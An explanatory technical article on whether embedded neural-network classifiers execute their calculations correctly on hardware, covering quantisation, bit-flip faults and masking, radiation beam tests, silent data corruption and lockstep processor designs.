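# Platform integrity of embedded AI: checking that a neural network's calculations were executed correctly

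## What it means for a neural network to run correctly

Platform integrity is the property that a device's hardware correctly performed the calculations of the neural network deployed on it. The term matters most for embedded classifiers, which are neural networks inside a device, such as a car's camera unit, a sorting machine or a satellite, that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually train and test such a network on ordinary computers and then copy it onto a small chip. Their tests measure how good the network is, but give no assurance that it will run correctly two years later on a chip that has aged or has just been struck by a cosmic-ray particle. Doran and Veljanovska (2024) make the same distinction in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, writing that safe AI requires both dependable models and dependable execution of those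 models.

### From an image to a class

The basic operation of a neural network is the multiply-accumulate. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the products. A simple function then adjusts the sum, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer normally has one neuron per class, which outputs the score for that class. The device reports the class with the highest score. Many networks add a step called softmax, which turns the scores into confidence values that sum to one.

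Training sets a network's weights, which stay fixed after deployment. One run of the trained network on one input is called an inference. Even a small network needs a great many operations per inference. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (Mali, 2026) describes a zebra crossing detector that reduces each camera frame to 80 × 60 pixels and still performs 37.1 million multiply-accumulates per decision. This is why systems use accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips that do many of these operations in parallel.

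Training normally uses floating-point numbers, which have a fractional part and a very wide range. Small chips handle integers faster and with less energy, so developers often convert the finished network to 8-bit integers, a step called quantisation. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives the usual rule:

real value = (integer − zero point) × scale

With a zero point of 0 and a scale of 0.05, the integer 40 represents 2.0 and 41 represents 2.05, so 2.01 rounds to 40. Weights in this scheme range from −127 to 127, and the values passed between layers range from −128 to 127. The running sum inside a neuron needs more bits, typically 32, and the chip rescales and rounds it back to 8 bits before the next layer.

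### Doran's three environments

Hans Dermot Doran of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences gave platform integrity its present meaning in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, a discussion paper for the Embedded World Conference in Nuremberg in June 2022. Doran (2022) examines what could compromise a classifier in each of three environments. In the dataset environment, people collect and label the examples, and bias or tampering can enter. In the modelling environment, software trains the network. Doran was concerned about repeatability there, because two trainings on the same set of handwritten digits gave similar recognition rates but different sets of mistakes. The target environment is the hardware and software that perform the trained network's multiply-accumulates. Platform integrity belongs to this environment and concerns, in Doran's words, "whether the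 calculations have been performed correctly".

Timing integrity and memory integrity belong to the target environment too. Timing integrity means that the execution time stays within known limits, since detecting a pedestrian correctly is useless if the result arrives after the car has passed. This is hard to guarantee on graphics processors. When Doran ran the same simple vector addition 300 times on one, the execution time varied. Mali's detector, by contrast, takes exactly 2,269,477 clock cycles for every image. Memory integrity means that stored data, including the weights, remain correct.

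Memory integrity and platform integrity overlap. If a weight changes in memory, the chip can carry out every multiplication correctly and still not compute the output of the network that the developers released. Whether the calculation counts as correct depends on whether it is checked against the altered weights or the original ones.

### Correct compared with what

Doran mostly leaves the meaning of "correctly" to intuition, remarking that a correct execution performs as the source code would suggest. A more precise definition needs a reference function f that fixes everything that determines the output: the layers, the released weights, the number formats and the rounding rules. An inference on input x is correct if the device's output equals f(x). An altered weight therefore makes the execution incorrect whenever it changes the output, even if the multiplier works correctly.

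With integer arithmetic, a correct result can be defined as one that matches the reference in every bit. An integer multiplication has one right result, and a sum of integers is the same in any order as long as it does not overflow. Overflow is easy to rule out, since a 32-bit sum can hold more than 130,000 of the largest 8-bit products. Rounding needs more care, and the reference has to specify the rounding rule.

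Mali made such a comparison for a detector that runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer configures. The detector uses one-bit weights, so simple logic and counting replace most multiplications. A separate program, the integer model, computes what the hardware should compute, including the padding at the image edges. In simulation, Mali ran 639 test images through the engine, and every score, decision and stored word of the intermediate layers matched the model. On the physical board, Mali compared only scores and decisions, which also matched for all 639 images. The board result is slightly weaker because this check would have missed a wrong intermediate value that did not change the score.

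Integer arithmetic alone does not guarantee agreement, and Google warns that some hardware may deviate slightly from its specification. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (Yadav, 2026) shows how much a check depends on naming the reference. Yadav ran 8-bit scene classifiers on two microcontrollers and compared them with TensorFlow Lite's reference kernels, the plain routines that define each of its operations. One board, an ESP32-S3, first crashed on the main network because a routine from the chip's vendor wrote past the end of its memory. After a patch, it matched the reference on all 120 output values from 20 photographs. However, 111 of these values were at a limit of the 8-bit range, where outputs can match even if the values that produced them differ, so Yadav also compared the values just before softmax. None of those was at a limit, and all 120 matched.

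The other board, an RP2040, agreed with the reference at every layer before the one that averages over the image, and its values differed from that layer on. On the smallest network, the full set of outputs was exact for only 5 of 20 photographs. The cause within the averaging step is unknown, but the board gave the same deviating outputs on a second pass and, for a single test image, at two clock speeds, which points to the software rather than a hardware fault. The RP2040 therefore failed to reproduce the reference kernels but apparently ran its loaded program correctly. A check for hardware faults needs that loaded program as its reference. Carrying test results over to the device instead requires a comparison with the function that produced them, which may differ from the reference kernels. The desktop interpreter that Yadav used to measure accuracy did not reproduce those kernels either,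 and on one network it changed the predicted class for 6 of 300 images.

Quantisation can change a network's output even when every calculation is executed correctly. *SNN-MLIR* (2026), a paper on compiling networks whose neurons emit pulses, compares an 8-bit network with its floating-point original and finds that 83 of 20,000 output cells differ. The same 83 cells differed on a desktop processor and on an embedded one with a different instruction set. Both processors had computed the 8-bit function correctly, and the differences came from quantisation. The checking procedure in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) therefore records whether a repeated integer run gives an identical output, and separately reports the distance to the floating-point version as a tolerance. If the deployed network itself uses floating point, the order of additions can change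 the last digits, so exact equality may be too strict a test.

All these comparisons took place before deployment, on inputs for which someone had already worked out f(x). In the field, a camera delivers a new image every few milliseconds, and nobody knows f(x) for it in advance. A device can check its result only by calculating f(x) again or by testing for some property that a correct result must have.

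### A correct calculation that gives the wrong class

Correct execution means agreement with the reference function, whatever the true class of the input. Mali's detector is right on about 79% of the 639 test images and wrong on the other 132. The board calculated those 132 wrong answers exactly as the integer model prescribes, so by this definition it executed the network correctly each time, and the fault lies with the network. More training data or a larger network might correct some of these errors, but checking the chip would not.

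Robustness, the ability to cope with inputs altered naturally or maliciously, is separate for the same reason. When Mali reduced the contrast of the dashcam test frames to what the detector's cheap camera delivers, the integer model's accuracy fell to 47.7%. Adding a stage that stretches the contrast before the model runs brought accuracy back to 78.2%, but the arithmetic was correct both with and without it. An attacker who alters an image with a pattern people can't see likewise gets a wrong class from a correct calculation, and a second chip given the same image would produce the same wrong class.

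Formal verification is closer to platform integrity because it also aims at guarantees. It means proving mathematically that a network's function f has some property, for example that no small change to a given image can alter its class. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, point out that the proof tools mostly run on development computers, and that the guarantee may no longer hold once the network is moved to an embedded chip. Quantisation changes the function, different hardware rounds differently, and a flipped bit can change the result of a run. A proof about f therefore applies to the device only if the device has platform integrity.

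### Fault, error and failure

Fault, error and failure are the standard terms for the steps between a damaged transistor and a wrong answer. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues group them as the threats to dependability in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is a physical defect or disturbance. An error is the wrong value it causes inside the machine. A failure is the wrong service that someone outside the machine can observe, such as a car that does not brake.

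A transient fault leaves the hardware undamaged. *ITHICA* (2026) explains that neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from the chip's packaging, can cause one by depositing enough charge to flip a stored bit. A permanent fault remains in the hardware and may come from manufacturing, wear or a design mistake. A typical example is the stuck-at fault, in which one point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the input. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also describes faults that appear only at certain voltages or clock frequencies, so a chip that has one may pass a test in the workshop.

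A transient fault can have lasting effects. *AFarePart* (2025), a study of edge accelerators, separates bit flips in the weights from bit flips in the activations, the values passed between layers. Processing the next image overwrites a wrong activation, but a wrong weight stays in memory and is used in every inference until something reloads it.

*PHOENIX* (2026) lists three possible outcomes of an error: the output is still correct, the program crashes or hangs, or the machine delivers a wrong result without a crash, an alarm or any other sign. The third outcome is called silent data corruption. In a test described in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), a machine-learning accelerator under a proton beam labelled 39 consecutive images "bird" even though the images changed, and it reported no error.

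One common defence is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that the memory can detect or repair flipped bits. ECC protects stored data, but it does not help if the multiplier produces a wrong product, because the memory will then store the wrong value with valid extra bits. For calculations, industry usually uses lockstep, which means running the same work on two or more units and comparing the results. Detecting a fault is useful only if the system then responds, normally by moving to a safe state, a condition that is safe after a fault, such as a stopped machine. In road vehicles, the strictness of all these measures depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) grades from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent.

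### One flipped bit in a two-class network

A very small classifier can show how a fault may or may not become a failure. It has two inputs, two classes, 8-bit weights and no rescaling. The inputs are (2, 3). Class A has the weights (5, 2) and class B has the weights (1, 3).

- Score of A: 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 16
- Score of B: 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 11

A wins by 5. If a particle flips the lowest bit of A's weight 5, the weight changes from 00000101 to 00000100, which is 4. A's score drops to 14, and A still wins. If the same physical event instead flips bit 6 of B's weight 1, a bit worth 64, the weight becomes 65. B's score rises to 2 × 65 + 9 = 139, and B wins.

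Flipping a bit with place value v changes the score by v times the input that the weight multiplies. The table shows this change for several bits of B's first weight, numbered from bit 0. Bit 7 is the sign bit, with a place value of −128.

| Flipped bit | Weight becomes | Score of B | Winner (A has 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 11 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 15 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 19 | B |
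| 6 | 65 | 139 | B |
| 7 | −127 | −245 | A |

Flipping bit 3, 4 or 5 also makes B the winner, so five of the eight possible flips in this weight change the class. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight the most but leaves the class the same, because it lowers B's score. If the first input were 0, no flip in this weight would affect the result. Researchers who inject faults have to take this into account when choosing which bits to flip. *AFarePart* concentrates on the least significant bits of the weights, where flips generally have the smallest effect.

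### A wrong calculation that gives the right class

After the flip from 5 to 4, A still won, but with 14 instead of 16. By the definition, the execution was incorrect, since the reference function gives 16. One can object that the device exists to report a class, that it reported the right one, and that stopping a machine over a harmless flip costs money. In the vocabulary above, the flip caused an error but no failure.

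Suppose the weight is still 4 when the next input, (2, 7), arrives. The intact network gives A a score of 2 × 5 + 7 × 2 = 24 and B a score of 2 × 1 + 7 × 3 = 23, so A should win. With the altered weight, A gets only 22 and B wins. The flip now causes a misclassification, though it did no harm on the previous image, where a check of only the winning class would have missed it. Matching classes can also hide different outputs when there is no hardware fault, as on Yadav's RP2040. On the smallest network, its outputs matched the reference exactly for 5 of 20 photographs, while its class matched for 18, so someone comparing only classes on a handful of images could easily have concluded that the two computed the same function.

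Whether a wrong score counts as a failure when the class is still right depends on how the rest of the machine uses the score. Mali's detector averages the margin between score and threshold over the last four frames, and reports "not sure" when the average falls in a middle band. An error too small to turn a crossing into no crossing can still turn it into "not sure", and can also affect the answers for the next three frames.

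## How hardware faults produce wrong answers without any alarm

### From a disturbance to a wrong value

Cosmic rays release neutrons when they hit nitrogen and oxygen atoms high in the atmosphere. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level in New York, and the rate is roughly 500 times as high for an airliner at 40,000 feet at high latitudes. Most of these neutrons pass through a chip without flipping a stored bit.

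A particle can also strike the logic between the memory cells and cause a short voltage pulse. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) explain in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* that such a pulse matters only if it reaches a flip-flop, a cell that stores one bit at each clock tick, just as the flip-flop takes in its input. A drop in supply voltage slows the transistors, so a signal may arrive after the tick, and the flip-flop then stores a wrong value. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) write in *RAPID-DNN* that small accelerators are prone to faults because of heat, ageing and the low voltages that designers choose to save energy. Wear may cause a permanent stuck-at fault. Attackers can cause some of these disturbances on purpose.

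The wrong bit may be in a weight, an activation, a neuron's running sum or a control signal that determines which data the accelerator fetches next. If it is in a running sum, the neuron passes a wrong activation to the next layer, where many neurons multiply it by their own weights. *An Automotive Case Study on the Limits of Approximation for Object Detection* (Caro, Tabani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error usually spreads to more and more values on the way to the final scores but gets weaker in each, and that some deviations cancel out.

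A brief disturbance can have a lasting effect on an FPGA, because the chip stores the layout of its circuits in a configuration memory, and a flipped bit there can change the circuit itself. *FAT* (2020), a paper on training networks to tolerate faults, explains that the error is then permanent unless the system takes measures such as scrubbing, which repeatedly checks and repairs the configuration memory.

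### Why most errors disappear

Some errors never affect a calculation, because the program overwrites the bad value before reading it or because the flipped bit is in a part of the chip that the design doesn't use. Engineers call this masking. The network's own operations mask many of the remaining errors.

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, studied this in a simulated accelerator built around a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate units that pass data to their neighbours at each clock tick. To bring each 32-bit sum back to 8 bits, the chip divides it by a power of two, rounds it and clips it to the 8-bit range. Suppose that the correct sum is 1,010, the divisor is 64, and the activation function replaces negative values with zero:

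| Flipped bit of the sum | Sum becomes | After division, rounding and clipping | After the activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,010 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,018 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 5,106 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 1,049,586 | 127 | 127 |
| 31 (sign) | −2,147,482,638 | −128 | 0 |

Rounding removes the flip in bit 3. Clipping reduces the activation caused by the flip in bit 20 from 16,400 to 127, which is still far from the correct value of 16. If the correct sum had been negative, the activation would have been zero, and any flip that left the sum negative would have made no difference. Many image classifiers also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. A wrong value does not affect the result if both it and the correct value are smaller than the largest of the others.

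In each simulated run, Jonckers and colleagues flipped one randomly chosen bit at a random moment and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. The most sensitive registers were the 32-bit accumulators, which hold the running sums longest. In a simple three-layer network for handwritten digits, up to about 25% of the flips in these registers changed the predicted class. In LeNet, a small network with convolution and pooling layers, at most about 2.5% did so for the same digits. This rose to 30% when a version of LeNet classified colour photographs, a harder task on which its accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 98.6% for the digits. The team suggests that a less accurate network has smaller margins between its scores, so a smaller error can change which class scores highest.

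Masking is just as visible in real hardware. Agiakatsikas and colleagues put a chip running ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, in a neutron beam and recorded 5,985 runs. The output was exactly right in 2,964 runs, and 89 runs crashed. The output numbers were wrong in the other 2,932, but the class changed in only 46 of these. The share of wrong outputs was high partly because the team had switched off scrubbing to let flipped bits accumulate. The share of silent corruptions that left the class unchanged, about 98%, carries over better to normal use.

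### The bits and circuits that matter most

Flipping one bit of an integer changes its value by that bit's place value. In a floating-point number, the effect depends much more sharply on which bit flips, because some bits form an exponent that sets the number's size and others form a fraction that refines it. In the common 16-bit format, for example, flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives 32,768.

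*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured this divide in 16 networks by flipping the same bit in every number of a chosen layer's output. In MobileNetV3, an image classifier designed for phones, flipping any one of the ten fraction bits of the 16-bit format lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Image generators tolerated errors only in the lowest six fraction bits. Flips in the upper exponent bits were catastrophic. Low fraction bits were also harmless when permanently stuck. Exponent bits stuck at 1 pushed values towards overflow, while those stuck at 0 typically did little harm.

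Sensitivity to faults also differs by layer. When Mubarik and colleagues added the same small amount of noise to a speech recogniser's layers, one at a time, the word error rate barely changed for some layers but rose by almost 87 percentage points for another. The pattern depends on the network, so Debnath and colleagues inject faults into each layer of a network before deciding which accelerator should run which layers.

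Errors in control circuits can do more harm than errors in the arithmetic. For each of three networks, Tyagi and colleagues injected more than two million faults into a detailed simulation of the Ethos-U55, an Arm accelerator for small embedded devices. The block that steers data to and from the multipliers and the block that decodes the weights were the most vulnerable. The block that applies activation functions takes up almost the same area as the data-steering block but was far less sensitive, because its operations mask many errors. None of the four versions of the accelerator met the target the team derived for ASIL D.

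In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated part of a data-centre graphics processor at the level of individual logic gates. They introduced one stuck-at fault at a time and compared the memory after each run with that of a fault-free run. The simulations used 63 small test programs, took more than three million hours of simulator time and produced about 25,000 cases of silent data corruption. Faults in the control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of the processing unit they were in. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted less, but most of the faults were in these units because they fill most of the chip.

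About half of all the corrupted values were zero, often because a control fault had cancelled the calculation and left the zeros that were in memory at the start. In a device that reuses its memory, the same fault might leave values from the previous image instead, which would look even more plausible. Of the corruptions that were bit flips, fewer than 40% involved a single bit. Only 1% of all corrupted values were infinities or "not a number" codes, so checking only for those would miss almost all the corrupted values. The test programs were simple calculations such as matrix multiplications, so the study doesn't show how many of the corruptions would have changed a classifier's answer.

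### Fault injection and beam tests

All but one of the experiments described so far used fault injection, in which researchers change a value at a chosen place and time and observe the effect. The method is easy to repeat and lets them trace an error from register to register, but the results depend on which faults they inject. For example, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the object detector YOLOv3 had a misdetection rate in a neutron beam 8.66 times the rate estimated by injecting single-bit flips. The gate-level results help explain why single-bit flips don't represent real faults well.

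In a beam test, a particle accelerator exposes a real chip to years' worth of natural radiation in hours while the chip runs its program. The faults are real, but researchers see little more than the chip's outputs and learn little about wear, which develops over years. *Diverse Redundancy & Testability* (Saxena, 2021), a set of slides from the chip maker NVIDIA, therefore reports results from both beam tests and fault injection for object detection. In beam tests equivalent to about 2,000 years of natural neutrons, the chips produced no silent corruption as long as ECC protected both the external and the on-chip memory. However, fewer than 40% of the injected permanent faults were masked, and ECC and similar memory checks don't catch all permanent faults.

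A beam test also may not show how long an error would last. Agiakatsikas and colleagues reset the board after every wrong output, which ended each corruption as soon as they noticed it. Longer undisturbed runs can give quite different results. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a digit classifier built from pulse-emitting neurons on an FPGA kept a stable accuracy of about 82% through neutron runs of about 20 minutes, but its accuracy dropped suddenly and sharply in two of six runs lasting around four hours. The network was still learning during these long runs, so its weights could change for reasons other than radiation. Even so, a test that stopped after 20 minutes would probably have missed the drops.

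### Thirty-nine birds

The most detailed record of a lasting silent corruption comes from the proton-beam test with the 39 "bird" answers, described in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026). The test used a small commercial board whose main chip, a Zynq, combines a processor with FPGA logic. The processor ran Linux, the FPGA logic contained an open-source accelerator called Tensil, and a separate memory chip without ECC held the model. The network, a small image classifier called ResNet-20, had to classify ten photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. The photographs covered six of those classes and included no birds. The network classified all ten correctly before the beam was on.

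In each block of the test, the software loaded the accelerator's circuit, tested a small region of memory and classified 100 randomly chosen images in about 2.3 seconds. It then reloaded the circuit and the model. The protons had energies of 20, 40 or 58 million electronvolts. A narrow beam aimed mainly at the Zynq chip, and a wider one also covered the memory chip and other parts of the board. The board had no scrubbing and no second calculation to compare against, because the team wanted to measure an unprotected system first.

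Of the 92 blocks launched, 83 finished. The work stopped seven times. Restarting a program fixed two of these stops, a reboot or board reset fixed four, and one required the team to switch off the beam and cycle the power. These failures were easy to notice because the system stopped producing answers.

The two output-corruption events were silent, and none of the monitors examined what the accelerator had calculated. In one event, at 40 million electronvolts, a block finished with three wrong answers, but the record of their order is lost. In the other, at 58 million electronvolts, the first 61 answers in the block were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird". The program kept running without an error message, and answers still arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The Linux log contained nothing relevant, and the power readings were in their usual range. The memory test had also passed,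 but it ran before the first image and covered only 0.5% of the memory.

The sequence of answers rules out some explanations. An old image stuck in the input can't be the cause, since no image showed a bird. The output hadn't frozen on the last correct answer, because that was "dog". If all the scores had dropped to zero, the program would have reported "airplane", the first class on its list. Memon and colleagues consider a corrupted constant in the last layer, a stuck circuit in the arithmetic, and a damaged instruction sequence that skipped layers, but they can't tell from their data which of these occurred or exclude other causes.

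It is also unclear how long the error would have lasted. It was still present after 39 images, about 0.9 seconds, when the scheduled reload ended the block. The next block failed to start. The reload may have fixed the error, and an unrelated fault may then have stopped the next block. If both problems had the same cause, the damage was somewhere the reload doesn't reach, and all three candidate explanations would be wrong.

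The lost records are a serious limitation. The team has the predicted classes for only 62 blocks and doesn't know why the others are missing. The gaps are largest at the two higher energies, where both output events occurred. At 58 million electronvolts, only 9 of the 21 blocks launched have records. Linux reported corrected memory errors in all eight blocks that finished without records in that run, so more wrong answers may have gone unseen. The software also saved only the winning class, not the scores.

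All nine events happened under the wider beam. The cause might be the memory chip or something else outside the Zynq, but every wide-beam test came after the narrow-beam ones, so accumulated radiation could also be responsible. Two output events on one board are too few to give a good estimate of how often such corruption would occur in a satellite, let alone in a car. The test does show that an accelerator can be wrong on every image for almost a second while all the usual indicators of system health look normal.

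### The argument that checking is unnecessary

One objection to checking a device's calculations is that it would remove only a tiny share of wrong answers. Every classifier gets some inputs wrong even on perfect hardware, and hardware faults add far fewer errors. On this view, the money would be better spent on a better network.

The figures support the premise that faults add few errors. Suppose a camera classifies 25 images per second and gets 1% of them wrong, which makes 900 wrong answers per hour. Agiakatsikas and colleagues reported 46 misclassifications, which scales to roughly one event in 93 million hours at the natural neutron rate at sea level. Even if every such event made all answers wrong for the next 1,000 hours, the average over many devices would be only about one extra wrong answer per hour. Wear and manufacturing defects would add more, but the network's own mistakes would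 probably still outnumber those caused by faults.

Caro and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence for the sceptic. They ran YOLOv3 on driving videos with simplified 16-bit arithmetic and randomly flipped bits in the results of additions and multiplications. The detector averaged its confidence in each object over the last three frames and kept the object if the average was above 50%. With around 100,000 flips per frame, it scored 95.4% on detecting vehicles, measured against the original 32-bit network. The 16-bit version without simplified arithmetic or flips scored 96.3%. They conclude that sporadic misdetections are irrelevant to driving decisions, especially as cars often have several sensors covering the same area.

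Averaging over three frames helps only when errors are sporadic. If a car has a confidence of 90% in two frames and a fault reduces it to zero in the third, the average is 60% and the detector keeps the car. If the fault lasts for two frames, the average falls to 30% and the detector drops the car, so averaging would not have helped with 39 wrong answers in a row. The averaging experiment used random errors, and the team flipped only fraction bits because they assumed that the sign and exponent circuits would still work at low voltage. That is a reasonable model of a chip running at slightly too low a voltage, but not of a stuck control signal or a corrupted weight.

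*Hardware faults that matter* (2022) warns that permanent faults may cause an object detector to report a ghost object or miss a real one on consecutive images. A program that tracks objects from frame to frame could then treat the ghost as real. Chip makers would benefit if neural networks were resilient enough for permanent faults to be left alone, because they could then sell chips with small defects. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) examined this idea and found that such faults can affect every inference and greatly reduce accuracy.

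A network can also repeat a mistake when the hardware is working correctly, for instance by missing a pedestrian in dark clothing for as long as that person is in view. Multiplying error rates therefore doesn't show how rare a run of mistakes is. But because the tested network already makes such mistakes, developers can find them in recorded drives, estimate how often they happen, and retrain the network or add another type of sensor. A hardware fault that appears two years after the tests is in none of those recordings. The wrong answers it causes may also persist when the scene changes, as the "bird" answers did.

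The 1% error rate that the sceptic uses as a baseline for the deployed device is a test result for the reference function f. A device with a lasting fault computes some other function, whose accuracy nobody has measured. For example, a classifier stuck on "bird" would be right on 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes, however accurate f was. The 1% figure applies to the device only while it computes f, or something close enough to f to have the same accuracy. Execution checks are one way to find out whether it still does.

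The argument holds where the harm from wrong answers adds up, as when a shop uses cameras to estimate how many customers pass each shelf or a phone sorts holiday photographs. A run of 39 mistakes then does about as much harm as 39 separate ones, so the average error rate is the right measure and running every inference twice would be wasteful. The argument also holds for many transient faults in more demanding devices, provided that ECC protects the memory and the next image overwrites the error. A cheap camera that gets stuck on one class is still useless until someone restarts it, but reloading the model every night would limit the damage from many such faults with almost no overhead.

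## Lockstep processors: comparing two executions step by step

A device in the field can check a result by calculating it twice, and lockstep processors do this in hardware. Two cores, the parts of a chip that execute a program's instructions, run the same program on the same data. In tightly coupled lockstep, a circuit called the comparator compares their outputs in every clock cycle, while in loosely coupled lockstep the system compares only finished results, such as the class assigned to each image.

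### One comparison per clock cycle

The comparator compares the signals that leave each core. In the radiation-tolerant chip that *Trikarenos* (2024) describes, these include instruction fetches and data requests. A fetch carries the address of the next instruction, so the comparator soon detects a core that has gone to the wrong part of the program. A write carries an address and a value, so the comparator can detect a wrong result when the core stores it.

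In most designs one core runs slightly behind the other, so that the two are in different states when a disturbance hits both at once. According to Texas Instruments' manual for its DRA821 processors (2020), the chip copies every input of the first core, delays the copy by two clock cycles and feeds it to the second core. It also delays a copy of the first core's outputs by two cycles and compares it with the second core's current outputs.

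In the two-class network from the first section, the correct scores are 16 for A and 11 for B. Suppose a particle flips a bit in one of the first core's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on, and changes a weight from 5 to 4. In this example, each core writes only one value per cycle, which keeps the trace short.

| Clock cycle | First core writes | Second core writes | Comparator |
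|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | score of A: 14 | nothing yet | nothing to compare |
| 2 | score of B: 11 | nothing yet | nothing to compare |
| 3 | class: A | score of A: 16 | 14 ≠ 16, alarm |

Both cores arrive at class A. If the program had kept the scores in registers and written only the class, the comparator would have found no difference.

Chips react to an alarm in different ways. On the microcontrollers described in Microchip's *Dual Core Lockstep*, a mismatch resets the processor directly. Texas Instruments' 2011 white paper *Hercules™ Microcontrollers* describes a separate error module that can interrupt the program or change the voltage on an error pin. A second chip that monitors this pin can then put the machine into its safe state, even if the faulty processor no longer works.

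### The sphere of replication

The sphere of replication is the part of the system that exists twice. At its edge, the hardware copies the inputs and compares the outputs. Anything outside the sphere exists only once, so both cores receive the same data from it, even if the data is wrong.

In Arm's Cortex-R processors, which many safety microcontrollers use, the sphere of replication contains little more than the logic of the two cores, which share one set of caches and memories. Freescale made the sphere larger in its MPC564xL microcontrollers by also duplicating the bus, the interrupt controller and the memory controller.

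Designers rarely duplicate the memory itself, because error-correcting codes (ECC) protect stored data with much less extra memory. Eight extra bits per 64-bit word are enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two, so the memory grows by an eighth instead of doubling. Embedded Computing Design's *Addressing functional safety applications with ARM Cortex-R5* describes using ECC for the memories, separate checks for the buses and lockstep for the processor's logic.

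A weight can be corrupted on its way from memory to the cores. ECC circuits traditionally sat inside the memory block, where they checked a weight before it crossed the bus. A bit that flips on the bus then goes unnoticed, because both cores receive the same wrong weight. On the Hercules chips, Texas Instruments moved the ECC circuit into the processor, so it checks the weight after the transfer. The chips also protect the address lines with parity, an extra bit that reveals a single flip. Without parity, a fault on an address line could cause the processor to fetch the wrong weight along with that weight's valid ECC bits.

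Flips can also accumulate in a word that the program seldom reads, until there are too many for the error-correcting code (ECC) to repair. *SentryCore* (2024) describes an open-source control processor that addresses this with scrubbers on its two ECC-protected memory banks.

### SafeLS, an open lockstep core

*SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes a lockstep design from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The team made a lockstep version of NOEL-V, a commercial core by Frontgrade Gaisler that uses the open RISC-V instruction set, and built it into a complete chip design with two ordinary cores and two lockstep pairs. As far as they knew, no earlier open-source lockstep core had been part of a complete chip design.

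Each pair looks like a single core to the rest of the chip. The first core receives its inputs immediately and the second after a programmable delay, typically two or three cycles. SafeLS holds back the first core's outputs for the same time and passes them on only if they match the second core's. This is stricter than the DRA821 scheme, which delays only a copy of the outputs. There, the wrong score of 14 would already be on its way to memory when the alarm came. On a mismatch, SafeLS raises an interrupt and leaves the response to the system.

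The team could have compared the cores after each stage of instruction processing, which would catch errors sooner. But this requires changes deep inside an already verified core, which engineers would then have to verify again. Sarraseca and colleagues argue that faster detection is unnecessary and give a car's brakes as an example. The braking function has to reach a decision within 200 milliseconds and runs every 50 milliseconds. Even if the system discovers an error only at the end of one run, the next run can finish in time, provided that two errors in a row are sufficiently unlikely. This works for transient faults, but a permanent fault would probably spoil the next run too, and the car would then need a safe state.

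SafeLS currently duplicates the first-level caches, the small fast memories closest to each core, although parity already protects them. Parity can't repair a flipped bit, but the next memory level always holds an intact copy. The team therefore plans to stop duplicating these caches, which would save area and power but require more intrusive changes. Their short paper reports that the design works but gives no fault-injection results, so the best figures on what a comparator detects come from Arm's processors.

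### Two copies detect, three can outvote

A lockstep pair is a one-out-of-two arrangement, in which one deviating copy is enough to trigger the safe reaction. The comparator can detect that the two values differ but not which is right. An Infineon product manager writes in Electronic Design's *How Does Lockstep Architecture Enhance MCU Performance?* that a pair can continue with the good core after a fault. Identifying the good core requires evidence from outside the comparison. The same article describes Nortel's DMS-100 telephone exchange, whose two lockstepped processors each had their own memory. When they diverged, the cause was usually a parity error in one of the memories, which the system could use to determine which side to keep.

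With three copies, the majority supplies this evidence. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, a voter passes on the value that at least two copies produce. *The Arm Triple Core Lock-Step (TCLS) Processor* (Iturbe, Venu and colleagues, 2019) describes an experimental design with three Cortex-R5 cores, prototyped for the computer of an Airbus telecom satellite. Its voter takes the majority separately for each bit. If the cores put out 0110, 0100 and 0110, the vote gives 0110, and only the second core differs from it. If they put out 0110, 0101 and 0011, the vote gives 0111, a value that none of them calculated. A separate circuit therefore compares the complete outputs, and the processor goes into a fail-safe state if all three differ.

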